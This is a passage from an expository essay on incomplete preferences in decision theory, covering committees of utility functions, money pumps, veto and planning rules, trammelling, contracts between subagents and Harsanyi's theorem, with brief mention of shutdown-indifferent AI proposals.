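If we add 6 points to one score of each of the two bad prizes, the new gamble must be better than D. In its first two rows, u1 is always 10 and u2 averages 0, so together these rows are as good as A. The last two rows are together as good as B. Each pair of rows has a total chance of one half, so by Independence the whole gamble is as good as a fair lottery over A and B. The agent must therefore prefer that lottery to D, which Negative Dominance forbids.

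Lederman proves similar results for agents that are averse to risk when one score varies, and for agents that can make some trade-offs between the scores. A committee can satisfy both axioms if its members value the scores differently. Suppose we add a member that gives a site 1 if both scores are at least 4, and 0 otherwise. D gets 1 and the lottery gets 0, so they are now unranked. Lederman uses members of this kind to show that a set of utility functions need not violate Negative Dominance. However, the agent then no longer values a gamble over housing or wildlife at its average.

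An agent that does value such gambles at their average has to give up one of the axioms. If it gives up Negative Dominance, it must prefer some lotteries because of a feature that none of their prizes has, even if it has no taste for gambling. If it gives up Independence, it can regard two gambles as each exactly as good as D without regarding a coin toss between them as equally good. Lederman develops a theory without Independence, in which the agent values a lottery at its average only if all the prizes are ranked against each other. The usual justification for breaking Independence is risk aversion, but most defenders of risk aversion hold only that people are permitted to be risk averse. Here even a risk-neutral agent would have to break the axiom. Lederman doesn't find either solution fully satisfying.

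Some philosophers would give up incompleteness instead. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) combines Negative Dominance with the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incompleteness. The second principle is attractive for a committee whose members are people, such as a trustee's heirs. Lederman notes that a similar principle for abstract dimensions of value has less appeal, since housing and wildlife don't have interests of their own.

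### Stochastic dominance

There is also an argument for the left box that doesn't use expected utility. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend *Stochastic Dominance*, which requires an agent to prefer gamble G to gamble H if two conditions hold. First, for every possible prize X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as H to give something at least as good as X. Second, G is more likely to do so for at least one X. The left box meets both conditions because it offers A+ and B+ with the same chances as the right box offers A and B.

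This definition needs repair when prizes are unranked, as Lederman explains, following the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. Suppose one gamble gives (2, 2) with a probability just over two thirds and (0, 0) otherwise, and another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first gamble dominates by the definition, even though it is the only one that can end in (0, 0). The repaired version divides both gambles into slices of probability. One gamble dominates the other if the slices can be paired so that its prize is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The left box still dominates, since we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B.

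Francis and Gustafsson first reply to the argument from deference. Suppose one bet pays A+ if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and another pays the reverse. A fully informed agent would prefer one of these bets, but an agent that doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them. So an agent shouldn't always adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information.

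They also dispute Schoenfield's claim that a concern for outcomes gives no reason to take the left box. Unranked outcomes still have advantages over each other, and these can add up across states. In the planner's case, the left box is 11 points better for housing and 9 worse for wildlife on heads. On tails, it is 9 worse for housing and 11 better for wildlife. For each value, the left box's gain on one side of the coin is larger than its loss on the other.

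Their positive argument uses transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, which lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles give the same prize. The argument also assumes that exchanging two prizes between equally likely states makes no difference if one prize is at least as good as the other in every respect. It uses four gambles over three equally likely states, where O is a useless site worth (0, 0).

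| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | O |
| G2 | O | B | A |
| G3 | B | O | A |
| G4 | B | A | O |

Each gamble differs from the one before by a single exchange, and every exchange involves O, which is worse than both A and B. The agent must therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between G1 and G4. These two give the same prize in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. In the remaining states they differ only by an exchange of A and B, so the agent must be indifferent to that exchange too. The right box is therefore as good as a box with A on heads and B on tails, but the left box gives a better prize than that box whichever way the coin lands.

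Someone who wants to permit either box must reject one of these steps. Transitivity is already in doubt, because Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory must violate it if the theory forbids dispreferring an option that never does worse. Francis and Gustafsson show that a cycle follows from a stronger principle, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that is never worse than another and is better in at least one state. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states, with prizes (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+). The agent must prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, although all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

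Stochastic Dominance doesn't settle the choice between D and the lottery over A and B, because neither prize is better than D. Lederman proves that Stochastic Dominance is compatible with Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance for a separate reason. For example, someone might be offered either a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday or a coin toss between two others, one paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both pay and holiday linearly would presumably take the first job, even if they couldn't rank it against either of the others. This is a good reason to doubt Negative Dominance, but it relies on the same averaging that makes the lottery over A and B better than D.

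### Judging member by member

A committee that compares expected utilities member by member therefore takes the left box and prefers the lottery to D. The table compares this with the other views.

| View | Left or right box | Lottery over A and B, or D | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for each member | Left | Lottery | Negative Dominance |
| Lederman's alternative theory | Left | Either | Independence |
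| Competitiveness | Either | Either | Independence and Stochastic Dominance |

Neither of the committee's verdicts requires a common scale for the members' utilities, but the first is much more secure than the second. With a fair coin, the planner only needs to know how each member ranks the sites, because any utilities that preserve those rankings favour the left box. The second verdict, that the lottery is better than D, also depends on how large the differences in utility are. If the true utilities were the square roots of the scores, the lottery would be worth about 1.6 to each member and D worth 2, so both would prefer D.

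The planner's preference for the lottery also lasts only until the coin lands. The planner then has A or B. Neither is ranked against D, so maximality permits exchanging either one for D.

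## Sequences of trades: exploitation and its remedies

Maximality permits a planner to choose a coin toss between sites A and B over D, and then to swap whichever site the toss selects for D. The planner ends up with D for certain, even though both members rated the coin toss higher than D.

The same thing can happen without a coin. Suppose the planner holds A+ and is offered B in exchange. The two are unranked, so the planner may accept, and may then trade B for A for the same reason. The planner started with (11, 1) and now has (10, 0), a loss of one point on each utility function. Two trades can also produce a larger loss. A planner who trades C for A and then A for D drops from (7, 7) to (4, 4).

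Decision theorists call a series of choices like this a *money pump*. The best-known kind exploits preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The candidate pays the dean $20 for each of three contract changes and ends up with the original offer, $60 poorer. Nobody can exploit a committee this way, because every trade it unanimously prefers raises at least one member's score and lowers none. A committee can instead end up worse off by moving through a series of options it does not rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* begins its catalogue of self-defeating series of choices with unranked options.

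The drift is possible because B is unranked against A+ and stays unranked against A, which is slightly worse than A+. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this pattern "strong incompleteness" and points out that no utility function can represent it. Without this pattern there is nothing to exploit. Gustafsson notes that relabelling all the ties of an agent with complete preferences as unranked pairs would make the agent no easier to exploit.

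### Permitted losses and forced losses

The planner didn't have to make either swap. Gustafsson calls a money pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and *non-forcing* if rationality prohibits none of the steps but leaves at least one optional. The pump from A+ to A is non-forcing. A planner who tosses a fair coin at each offer keeps A+ half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time and ends with A a quarter of the time. The exploiter therefore succeeds against this planner only a quarter of the time, since a planner who stops at B has merely exchanged one site for another.

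An agent that chooses by strong maximality is safe from forcing pumps even if it looks no further than the next choice. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves this for any agent that has Suzumura consistent preferences and faces no uncertainty. A committee's preferences are Suzumura consistent because they are transitive.

Gustafsson nevertheless tries to show that the permitted loss is actually forced. The argument starts from the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. A planner who makes both swaps does that. So if there is nothing wrong with the planner's beliefs and preferences, at least one of the swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then A+ is gone and the planner has no preference between B and A, so it must be the first. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent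 does later, the first swap is irrational even if the planner would have stopped at B.

This gives a rule of precaution. The agent should not give up X if it might then choose a worse version of X and could not get anything it prefers to X. A planner that follows the rule keeps A+, which blocks the pump. The rule does not help if the planner must first choose between two menus, {A, B+} and {A+, B}. If it chooses {A, B+}, it may take A after passing up A+, and if it chooses {A+, B}, it may take B after passing up B+.

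Gustafsson's *Precaution Money Pump* then exploits the agent's caution. In the version for planners, the agent holds A+ and knows in advance that it will receive up to four offers, with the series ending as soon as it accepts one.

| Offer | If the planner accepts | If the planner refuses | Choice under precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10, 0) | Offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | A with one point less for housing (9, 0) | Offer 3 | Either |
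| 3 | B+ (1, 11) | Offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | B (0, 10) | Keeps A+ (11, 1) | Either |

The sequence is easiest to analyse backwards. At offer 4, B and A+ are unranked, so the planner might take B. Refusing offer 3 might therefore lead to B, which is worse than B+, and can't lead to anything better than B+, so precaution requires the planner to accept B+. At offer 2 the planner is in effect choosing between (9, 0) and B+, which are unranked, so either could happen. Refusing offer 1 might therefore lead to (9, 0), which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A. So the planner accepts A, although refusing all four offers would have kept A+. If the pairs stay unranked after further small losses, an exploiter can add more rounds at the start until the planner will accept a large loss to avoid the later offers.

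Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. Several are easy to grant for a committee, such as the assumption that if a pair of options stays unranked when the first gets slightly worse, it also stays unranked when the second does. When u1 ranks one option higher and u2 the other, a small enough loss to either option leaves both rankings unchanged.

Another assumption is that preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in even one possible situation, however unlikely. This makes sense in an argument about what rationality requires. But someone who only wants to know whether the planner will lose points has more reason to care whether anyone will ever make those four offers.

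The most contested assumption is *Decision-Tree Separability*, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson uses it to excuse the second swap. If a planner who gave up A+ could have a reason to refuse A that a planner who never had A+ lacks, we would no longer have to blame the first swap, so there would be no case for precaution and no forced loss.

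### Giving every member a veto

The simplest protection is to let any member block a swap. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a pizza eater made up of two members, one that wants pepperoni and one that wants mushrooms. If the eater has a plain pizza, it accepts either topping. Once it has a pizza with one topping, it refuses to swap for the other topping but accepts a pizza with both. Wentworth therefore reads a missing preference as a preference for whatever the agent already has, whereas an indifferent agent would switch back and forth as long as switching was free.

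Such a committee can produce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. We can place the options in a space with one dimension per member, so that one option is higher than another on every dimension exactly when the agent prefers it. The smallest number of dimensions that works is the ranking's *order dimension*, which is two for the six sites. This construction covers only sure outcomes, and Wentworth calls the extension to uncertainty "a wide-open problem".

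If an agent follows the veto rule, each swap leaves every member at least as well off as before, and so does any series of swaps. The planner needs no memory, foresight or common scale for u1 and u2. Even if an exploiter plans every offer in advance and the agent knows only the current one, the exploiter can't leave any member worse off.

However, the result depends heavily on where the agent starts. A planner who starts with A will move only to A+, one who starts with B only to B+, and one who starts with D only to C. A planner who starts with a useless site at (0, 0) will accept any of the six, so the order of the offers determines where the planner ends up. For example, if D comes first, the planner can never reach A+.

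Wentworth regards this path dependence as a useful feature of the model. A financial market is hard to exploit, but in general no single utility function describes it, because the traders' wealth depends on their past trades. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer. The market can't return to an earlier distribution of wealth, because no trader will volunteer to give wealth back. Wentworth suggests that people may also behave roughly like a committee of this kind.

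The veto rule also makes the agent miss gains. Suppose the planner holds A and could swap it for B, and then B for A+. Both members would be better off with A+ than with A, but u1 vetoes the first swap because B scores 0 for housing. Even if u1 looked ahead and agreed, u2 would veto the second swap, which lowers its score from 10 to 1. The members would have to approve both swaps together, with no way to back out, which is why Wentworth and David Lorell later turned to contracts between members.

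An older rule for agents with several probability distributions has the same strength and the same flaw. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley proposed that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for an alternative it prefers. Bewley called this assumption *inertia*. The central problem of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make the assumption precise and defend its rationality.

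The coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. At a 28% chance of heads it loses $3.84 on average, so a bettor with inertia refuses it. A second bet wins $12 on tails and loses $10 on heads. At a 70% chance of heads it loses $3.40 on average, so the bettor refuses that as well. But the two bets together pay $2 however the coin lands, so a bettor who considers them one at a time gives up a certain gain that they would accept if they considered the bets as a pair.

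Inertia is at least familiar human behaviour. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo and why they value things more once they own them. Psychologists usually count both tendencies as anomalies.

### Remembering what was turned down

An agent can safely accept swaps between unranked options if it remembers what it has given up and never chooses an option that all its utility functions rank below one it turned down earlier. A planner who has swapped A+ for B then refuses to trade B for A, because A is unanimously worse than A+. This policy allows more choices than the veto rule, since the planner may still swap A+ for B.

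The policy never requires the planner to take a worse option over a better one, provided the planner knows what offers are coming and its preferences are transitive. A planner with foresight won't move to a menu where every result is worse than something it is giving up, so every menu it reaches has at least one allowed option. Call that option X, and suppose the planner prefers some forbidden option Z to X. Z is forbidden because the planner turned down something better, W. By transitivity, W is also better than X, so the policy would have forbidden X too. The policy therefore forbids only options that the planner considers worse than the allowed ones or doesn't rank against them.

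Without foresight, the planner can be left with no permitted option. Suppose it swaps A+ for B, the permit for B unexpectedly lapses, and the only sites left are A and (9, 0). Both are worse than A+, so the policy forbids both. The planner needs an exception for such cases, and would presumably take A.

Gustafsson objects that A+ is a sunk cost. When the planner holds B and considers A, it can no longer get A+, so having turned down A+ is no reason to refuse A. This objection is strong against any policy that makes an agent choose what it now disprefers, but it is weaker here, because the planner has no preference between A and B and must break the tie somehow. If it does so by remembering A+, it gives up nothing it wants and avoids a loss that it can foresee. Gustafsson replies that a habit of breaking ties in one direction doesn't make it irrational to take A, which is true if only the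 options still available matter. But the planner can avoid the loss by keeping to the habit, even if taking A would not be irrational. *Choices without preferences* includes the sunk cost effect among the habits that incomplete preferences help to explain.

Seamus Bradley reaches a similar conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about a traveller who can't compare a diving holiday with a safari. Bradley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can be rational over a series of choices, but only if the connection between what it prefers and what it may choose is subtler than theorists usually assume. The planner, for example, never prefers B to A, yet on some histories it is permitted to choose B but not A.

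### Planning ahead

Remembering refused options doesn't help a planner that starts with A and could trade A for B, then B for A+. If the planner refuses B, it keeps A, which isn't worse than anything it has turned down, because it hasn't been offered A+ yet. To avoid missing the gain, it has to compare whole plans.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent should be *resolute*. Such an agent picks its favourite plan at the start, assuming it will carry the plan out, and then does so. The usual objection is that a resolute agent may have to act against its preferences halfway through. A commenter on Petersen's essay says that this feature belongs to David Gauthier's version of resoluteness, and that McClennen never spoke of acting against one's preferences. In the pump from A+ to A, the agent has three plans, which end with A+, B and A. It rules out the plan that ends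 with A because it prefers A+ to A. If it then chooses the plan that ends with B, keeping to the plan means turning down A, which it doesn't prefer to B.

Petersen's own rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, doesn't require this kind of resolve. At each choice the agent lists the plans still available and keeps those that pass strong maximality. It may then follow any of these plans that none of the others beat at an earlier point. This second condition is a partial tie-breaker and never requires a choice that the agent disprefers. The table shows where each rule can lead in three series of offers.

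| Rule | Starts with A+, may swap for B, then for A | Starts with A, may swap for B, then for A+ | The four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, one choice at a time | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ | A+, B+ or B |
| Precaution | A+ | B or A+ | A |
| Veto | A+ | A | A+ |
| Memory of refused options only | A+ or B | A, B or A+ | A+ or B+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A+ or B | B or A+ | A+ or B+ |

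Only the last rule avoids every loss and every missed gain in the table. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but do not require it to. The proofs cover agents that plan in different ways.

A *naive* planner picks an acceptable plan at each choice and starts following it, without considering whether it will later change its mind. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, a naive planner that faces no uncertainty always ends with an outcome that no other available outcome beats. Any plan it finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the planner follows it, and any continuation the planner later finds acceptable was part of an acceptable plan at the start. The same consistency holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on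 what the agent plans to do after it.

A *sophisticated* planner first works out what it would do at the last choice, then reasons backwards. This fails when the last choice is between unranked options, because the planner can't predict what it will do. Petersen borrows a solution from Wlodek Rabinowicz. The planner splits the problem into one version for each option it might choose there, solves each version, and adopts the solution it likes best. Strong maximality isn't enough to make this safe because it compares options locally, so A is acceptable on the menu {A, B} even though A+ was available elsewhere in the tree. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, the sophisticated planner is opportunistic. This holds even if probabilities depend on its later plans, as when a predictor fills a box according to what the agent will do.

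The result needs no separate proof for a resolute planner, because such a planner never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start. All the results assume Suzumura consistency, which a committee always has, and none requires a common scale.

In the coin toss over A and B, the planner has to choose before the toss what it will do in each case, and then stick to that plan. If it keeps whatever the toss gives it, each member can expect 5, so the plan is worth (5, 5). Swapping only A for D is worth (2, 7), and swapping only B for D is worth (7, 2). These three plans are unranked, so all are acceptable. Swapping in both cases is worth (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 5), so the planner rules it out. But Petersen's guarantee for naive planners concerns one continuation at a time, and each swap taken alone belongs to an acceptable plan. A planner who forgot its plan and chose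 again after the toss could therefore still be disposed to swap whichever way the coin landed.

Planning of this kind takes a lot of computation, because twenty yes-or-no choices in a row can lead to more than a million endings. The veto rule requires one comparison per offer.

### Does the agent end up with one complete ranking?

In the earlier example, the planner starts with A and can reach A+ by way of B. Dynamic Strong Maximality requires it to swap A for B, although the two are unranked. A commenter on Petersen's essay saw this as a problem for anyone who wanted the agent to stay neutral between A and B, since the agent will reliably switch to an unranked option that leads to an improvement. Petersen replied that the agent may still finish with either B or A+, so it hasn't acquired a preference between those two. Both are right about the example. Some sure gains require unranked swaps,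 so an agent can't refuse every such swap and still collect every sure gain. The veto rule refuses the swaps and misses those gains, while Dynamic Strong Maximality makes the swaps needed to get them.

The broader worry is that, over a long enough series of choices, such an agent will come to behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it can't happen if the agent knows the structure of its choices, or is uncertain about it but has considered all the possibilities. The agent picks among whole plans, and it could have followed any plan that was acceptable at the start. Once it is on its way to B+, we can predict the rest of its route, but this doesn't remove any plan from the set it was free to choose from.

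The argument doesn't cover options the agent never considered. Suppose the planner chooses B over A+, believing the choice to be final, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. An agent that wants to avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had must refuse. Although A and B are unranked, it then acts as if it ranked B above A because of its earlier choice. Petersen concedes that this is trammelling and sets a limit on it.

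If the new choices bring no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. If they do, suppose the agent's preferences are transitive and we can sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. Then the agent stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes, however many choices it faces. The six sites form three classes, {A, A+}, {B, B+} and {C, D}, and the planner stays free to choose among A+, B+ and C.

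Few committees divide their options into such neat classes. If we add the useless site at (0, 0), the planner can compare it with both A and B but still can't compare A with B, so the options no longer divide into classes. Another of Petersen's results requires only transitive preferences. Under it, the agent stays free to choose among any available options that are mutually unranked and that no option at all beats. This again protects A+, B+ and C, but not A, B and D. If the planner rarely saw the best sites, the options it had already turned down could therefore settle most of its actual choices. These results also leave out chance events. Petersen concludes that complete trammelling won't occur, and that what matters in practice is whether the agent loses the particular unranked pairs someone cares about.

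Wentworth objects to the definition. On Petersen's account, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Wentworth thinks all the trammelling still happens, but at the first moment, where the definition doesn't count it. For some uses, such as an AI system that shouldn't care whether people shut it down, Wentworth wants to know what the agent will actually do, not just what it might permissibly have done.

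Petersen replies that an agent with a complete ranking would choose differently from the planner over repeated choices. From the menu {A, A+, B}, the planner may pick B today and A+ tomorrow. An agent that ranked A+ and B equally could do the same, but it would always choose B+ over A+, whereas the planner may choose A+ when B+ is on offer.

Petersen has a similar example for a single series of choices. The planner picks one site from {A, B+} and then another from {A+, B}, and builds on both. B+ and B have total scores of (1, 21), which no other pair beats. An agent that found A and B+ equally good would never choose that pair. At the second choice it would prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than A, it finds A as good as B+, and B+ is better than B. So the planner's behaviour rules out this complete ranking, but not all complete rankings, since an agent that cared only about wildlife would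 also choose B+ and B.

This is a general limit on what we can learn from one run. When there is no uncertainty and the number of outcomes is finite, Dynamic Strong Maximality always leads to an outcome that no other beats, and we can always find a complete ranking that puts that outcome at the top. Petersen remarks in the discussion of the essay that we can explain any past decision in several ways, and that the hard part is prediction. Another commenter agreed that incomplete preferences help in predicting an agent, but not that they help in designing one. If a complete ranking could have produced the same behaviour, a designer could build the agent with that ranking instead.

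The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". It can mean a psychological attitude, which is naturally incomplete, or what choices reveal, which is not. Lederman notes this distinction, and Mandler discusses it at length. Petersen's results concern which plans the agent's attitudes permit, while Wentworth's objection concerns the choices an observer would see. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show how hard it is to infer the attitudes from the choices when the observer can't control the menus. An engineer who can restart the agent many times from the same position has a better chance. If the agent sometimes ends with A+ and sometimes with B+, and does so just as readily after a small improvement to either, it isn't following one fixed ranking.

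## Contracts that turn the committee into one utility function

The veto rule protects every member from loss, but it can keep a planner at A even when swapping A for B and then B for A+ would leave both members better off. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that members who could make binding agreements would avoid this by trading away their vetoes until the committee acted like an agent with a single utility function.

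### The pizza contract

Their example is another pizza eater with two members, who rank three toppings as follows.

| Topping | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | Best | Middle |
| Mushroom | Middle | Worst |
| Anchovy | Worst | Best |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the eater can get from mushroom to pepperoni only by way of anchovy. The first member vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the second vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. An eater that starts with mushroom therefore keeps it.

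The members can do better by agreeing in advance to drop their vetoes some of the time. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the eater starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a 25% chance that it starts with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The member who would veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy agrees to allow it one time in three, and the member who would veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni agrees to allow it every time.

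| Final topping | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 75% | 50% |
| Anchovy | 25% | 25% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 25% |

Anchovy gains 25 percentage points from mushroom and loses 25 to pepperoni, so its share doesn't change. Overall, the contract only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both members want. The contract is random to keep anchovy's share fixed. If the first member dropped its veto completely, anchovy's share would rise to 75%, and a member that hated anchovy would refuse. With the odds balanced, it doesn't matter how much either member likes or dislikes anchovy.

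The same method works for other odds. If the two opportunities arise with probabilities p and q, the members allow the swaps with probabilities a and b, chosen so that pa = qb.

### From one contract to a complete ranking

The contract is possible because the eater's preferences are strongly incomplete. Anchovy is unranked against both mushroom and pepperoni, just as B is against A and A+. Wentworth and Lorell claim more generally that a committee with strongly incomplete preferences can gain from such a contract, so a committee with no such gains left must behave like a utility maximiser.

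Removing strong incompleteness is enough to give the agent a single utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. If it preferred X to Z, then Y would be unranked against two options that were ranked against each other, which is the pattern we have just removed. So the agent has no preference between X and Z either. We can therefore sort the options into levels, with no preferences within a level and a strict preference between any two levels. Numbering the levels from worst to best gives a utility function. The agent might still think of two options on the same level as unranked instead of equally good, but its choices would be the same either way.

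### A gain in expectation

A contract can benefit every member on average even if some member loses in each possible outcome. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the planner starts with A and can swap it for B, or starts with B and can swap it for A+. The members agree to allow both swaps.

| Coin | With vetoes | With the contract | Change in u1 | Change in u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | −10 | +10 |
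| Tails | B (0, 10) | A+ (11, 1) | +11 | −9 |
| Average | (5, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Each member expects to gain half a point, but whichever way the coin lands, one of them loses at least nine. The contract is a case of opaque sweetening. It offers the same chances of the same sites as the vetoes, except that A+ replaces A. But however the coin lands, the planner does not prefer the site it gets to the one the vetoes would have given it. Stochastic Dominance requires the planner to accept, because we can pair the contract's B with the vetoes' B, and its A+ with their A. Competitiveness, the principle that permits taking either box, permits the planner to refuse, so the argument for contracts is only as strong as the argument for taking the left box.

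The member that loses the toss will also prefer to have its veto back, so the agreement must be binding. The heirs in a trust could sign a contract that a court would enforce, but a planner that holds two values has to enforce the agreement itself.

The balancing trick also requires some chance of starting with anchovy. Suppose the eater is certain to start with mushroom and has an hour before it must eat. Offers of anchovy for mushroom arrive at random about once an hour, and offers of pepperoni for anchovy about three times an hour. If the eater accepts every offer, it has a 47% chance of ending with pepperoni, a 37% chance of ending with mushroom, and a 16% chance of ending with anchovy. Under the vetoes it would never end with anchovy. The first member therefore gains from accepting every offer only if its loss from going from mushroom to anchovy is less than about three times its gain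 from going from mushroom to pepperoni. The members could reduce the risk by refusing anchovy late in the hour, but not remove it.

Finally, the members must agree on the odds. If the first member in the original example thinks the eater has a 90% chance of starting with mushroom, it expects the contract to raise anchovy's share from 10% to 30%, so it may refuse to sign.

### Does the agent need a contract?

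The members' foresight is oddly inconsistent, since they consider only the current swap when casting a veto but every offer that might come when drafting a contract. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down, replies that the argument defeats only the short-sighted veto rule. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* likewise rejects the claim that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow plans it considers worse than other available plans.

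Consider the coin toss again. Before the coin lands, a planner that thinks ahead has four plans.

| Plan | Possible results | Expected utilities | Weight on u1 that makes it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | A or B | (5, 5) | None |
| Always swap | B or A+ | (5.5, 5.5) | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Swap A only | B | (0, 10) | 0.45 or less |
| Swap B only | A or A+ | (10.5, 0.5) | 0.5 or more |

Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out never swapping because always swapping is better for both members. It permits the other three plans. The planner avoids the waste without any contract between its members, and it still has no ranking of the three remaining plans. Petersen therefore challenged critics to name a commitment that such an agent would prefer to what it already does under the rule, and in this example there isn't one.

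This is a good reply to the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences must waste opportunities, but a weaker reply to the claim that the agent will act like a utility maximiser. A planner that decides always to swap does exactly what the contract would have required. As the last column shows, each of the three permitted plans is also the best plan for an agent that maximises some weighted sum of u1 and u2, and this does not depend on the particular numbers chosen.

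### Why every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum

Each plan gives every member an expected utility, so we can plot it as a point with one coordinate per member. If the agent can choose between plans at random before it starts, the set of achievable points is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Call a point *efficient* if no other achievable point is better for every member. For any efficient point x, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and at least one of them positive, such that

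w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ for every achievable point y.

The proof starts with all the points, achievable or not, that would be better than x for every member. These points fill a corner with its tip at x. The corner is convex, and since x is efficient, it doesn't overlap the achievable set. A flat surface always separates two convex sets that don't overlap. With two members the surface is a line, and with three it is a plane. It is called a *supporting hyperplane* because it touches the achievable set at x and keeps all of that set on one side. The weights describe the tilt of the surface, and none of them can be negative. The corner extends without limit in every member's favour, so if a member had a negative weight, raising its utility far enough would carry a point in the corner across the surface, but the whole corner lies on one side.

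*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies this result to two players who jointly build a machine and must agree on its policy. The converse also holds, except that a weight of zero can let a beaten option tie for best, as under Levi's test.

Given a plan, the result provides weights that would justify it. It doesn't show that the agent had those weights before choosing or will use them again. A planner could make one choice that fits a weight of 0.2 on housing and another that fits 0.8, and each could be efficient on its own menu.

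### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used a stronger assumption to reach a stronger conclusion. According to *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022), if both the individuals and society maximise expected utility, then only a weighted sum of individual utilities satisfies the Pareto principle. The same weights apply to every choice.

Suppose society ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function W, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then the expected value of W depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. When we mix two lotteries, the expected value of W for the mixture is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. The same is true of each individual's expected utility. The expected value of W must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities,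 plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, we can choose weights that aren't negative.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society has a complete ranking, which is the point in dispute. If a committee prefers X to Y exactly when all its members do, it already satisfies the Pareto principle. Without completeness, the theorem gives the committee no reason to adopt weights.

A better reason comes from choices the agent doesn't foresee. Suppose the planner makes two separate decisions, and the scores add up. The first offers 4 points of housing or 1 point of wildlife. The second offers 1 point of housing or 4 points of wildlife. The planner doesn't rank the options in either decision, so it might take wildlife in the first and housing in the second, for a total of (1, 1). The opposite choices would have given (4, 4).

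A planner would rule out this combination if it knew about both decisions in advance, but not if it learned of the second only after making the first. Remembering the options it had refused wouldn't help, because those were (4, 0) at the first decision and a total of (0, 5) at the second, and neither is better than (1, 1) for both members. A planner that uses the same weights both times can't make this mistake, because it takes wildlife in the first decision only if housing has a weight of 0.2 or less, and housing in the second only if housing has a weight of 0.8 or more.

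Any fixed, positive weights give this protection when the scores from separate decisions add up, so the members have a reason to agree on some weights even if none are correct. An agent that can foresee its choices needs fixed weights much less.

### What the weights leave open

None of this determines which weights the members should choose. Critch points out that a policy that maximises only the first player's utility is efficient, although two nations would hardly agree to it.

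Harsanyi's theorem doesn't identify the weights from preferences either. Danan notes that they are almost arbitrary unless we first fix the individuals' utility functions. If we multiply u1 by 10 and divide its weight by 10, every choice stays the same. Even with fixed functions, more than one set of weights can produce the same ranking. For example, if a third committee member is the average of u1 and u2, giving that member all the weight produces the same ranking as splitting the weight equally between u1 and u2.

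In 1994, Philippe Mongin refined Harsanyi's result by replacing the single social ranking with a rule that turns any list of utility functions into a social ranking. The rule must rank any two options using only the utilities of those two. Together with Harsanyi's other conditions, this requirement keeps the weights the same when the utility functions change. If the rule must also treat all individuals alike, the weights are equal. But equal weights are meaningful only if the units of the utility functions are meaningful.

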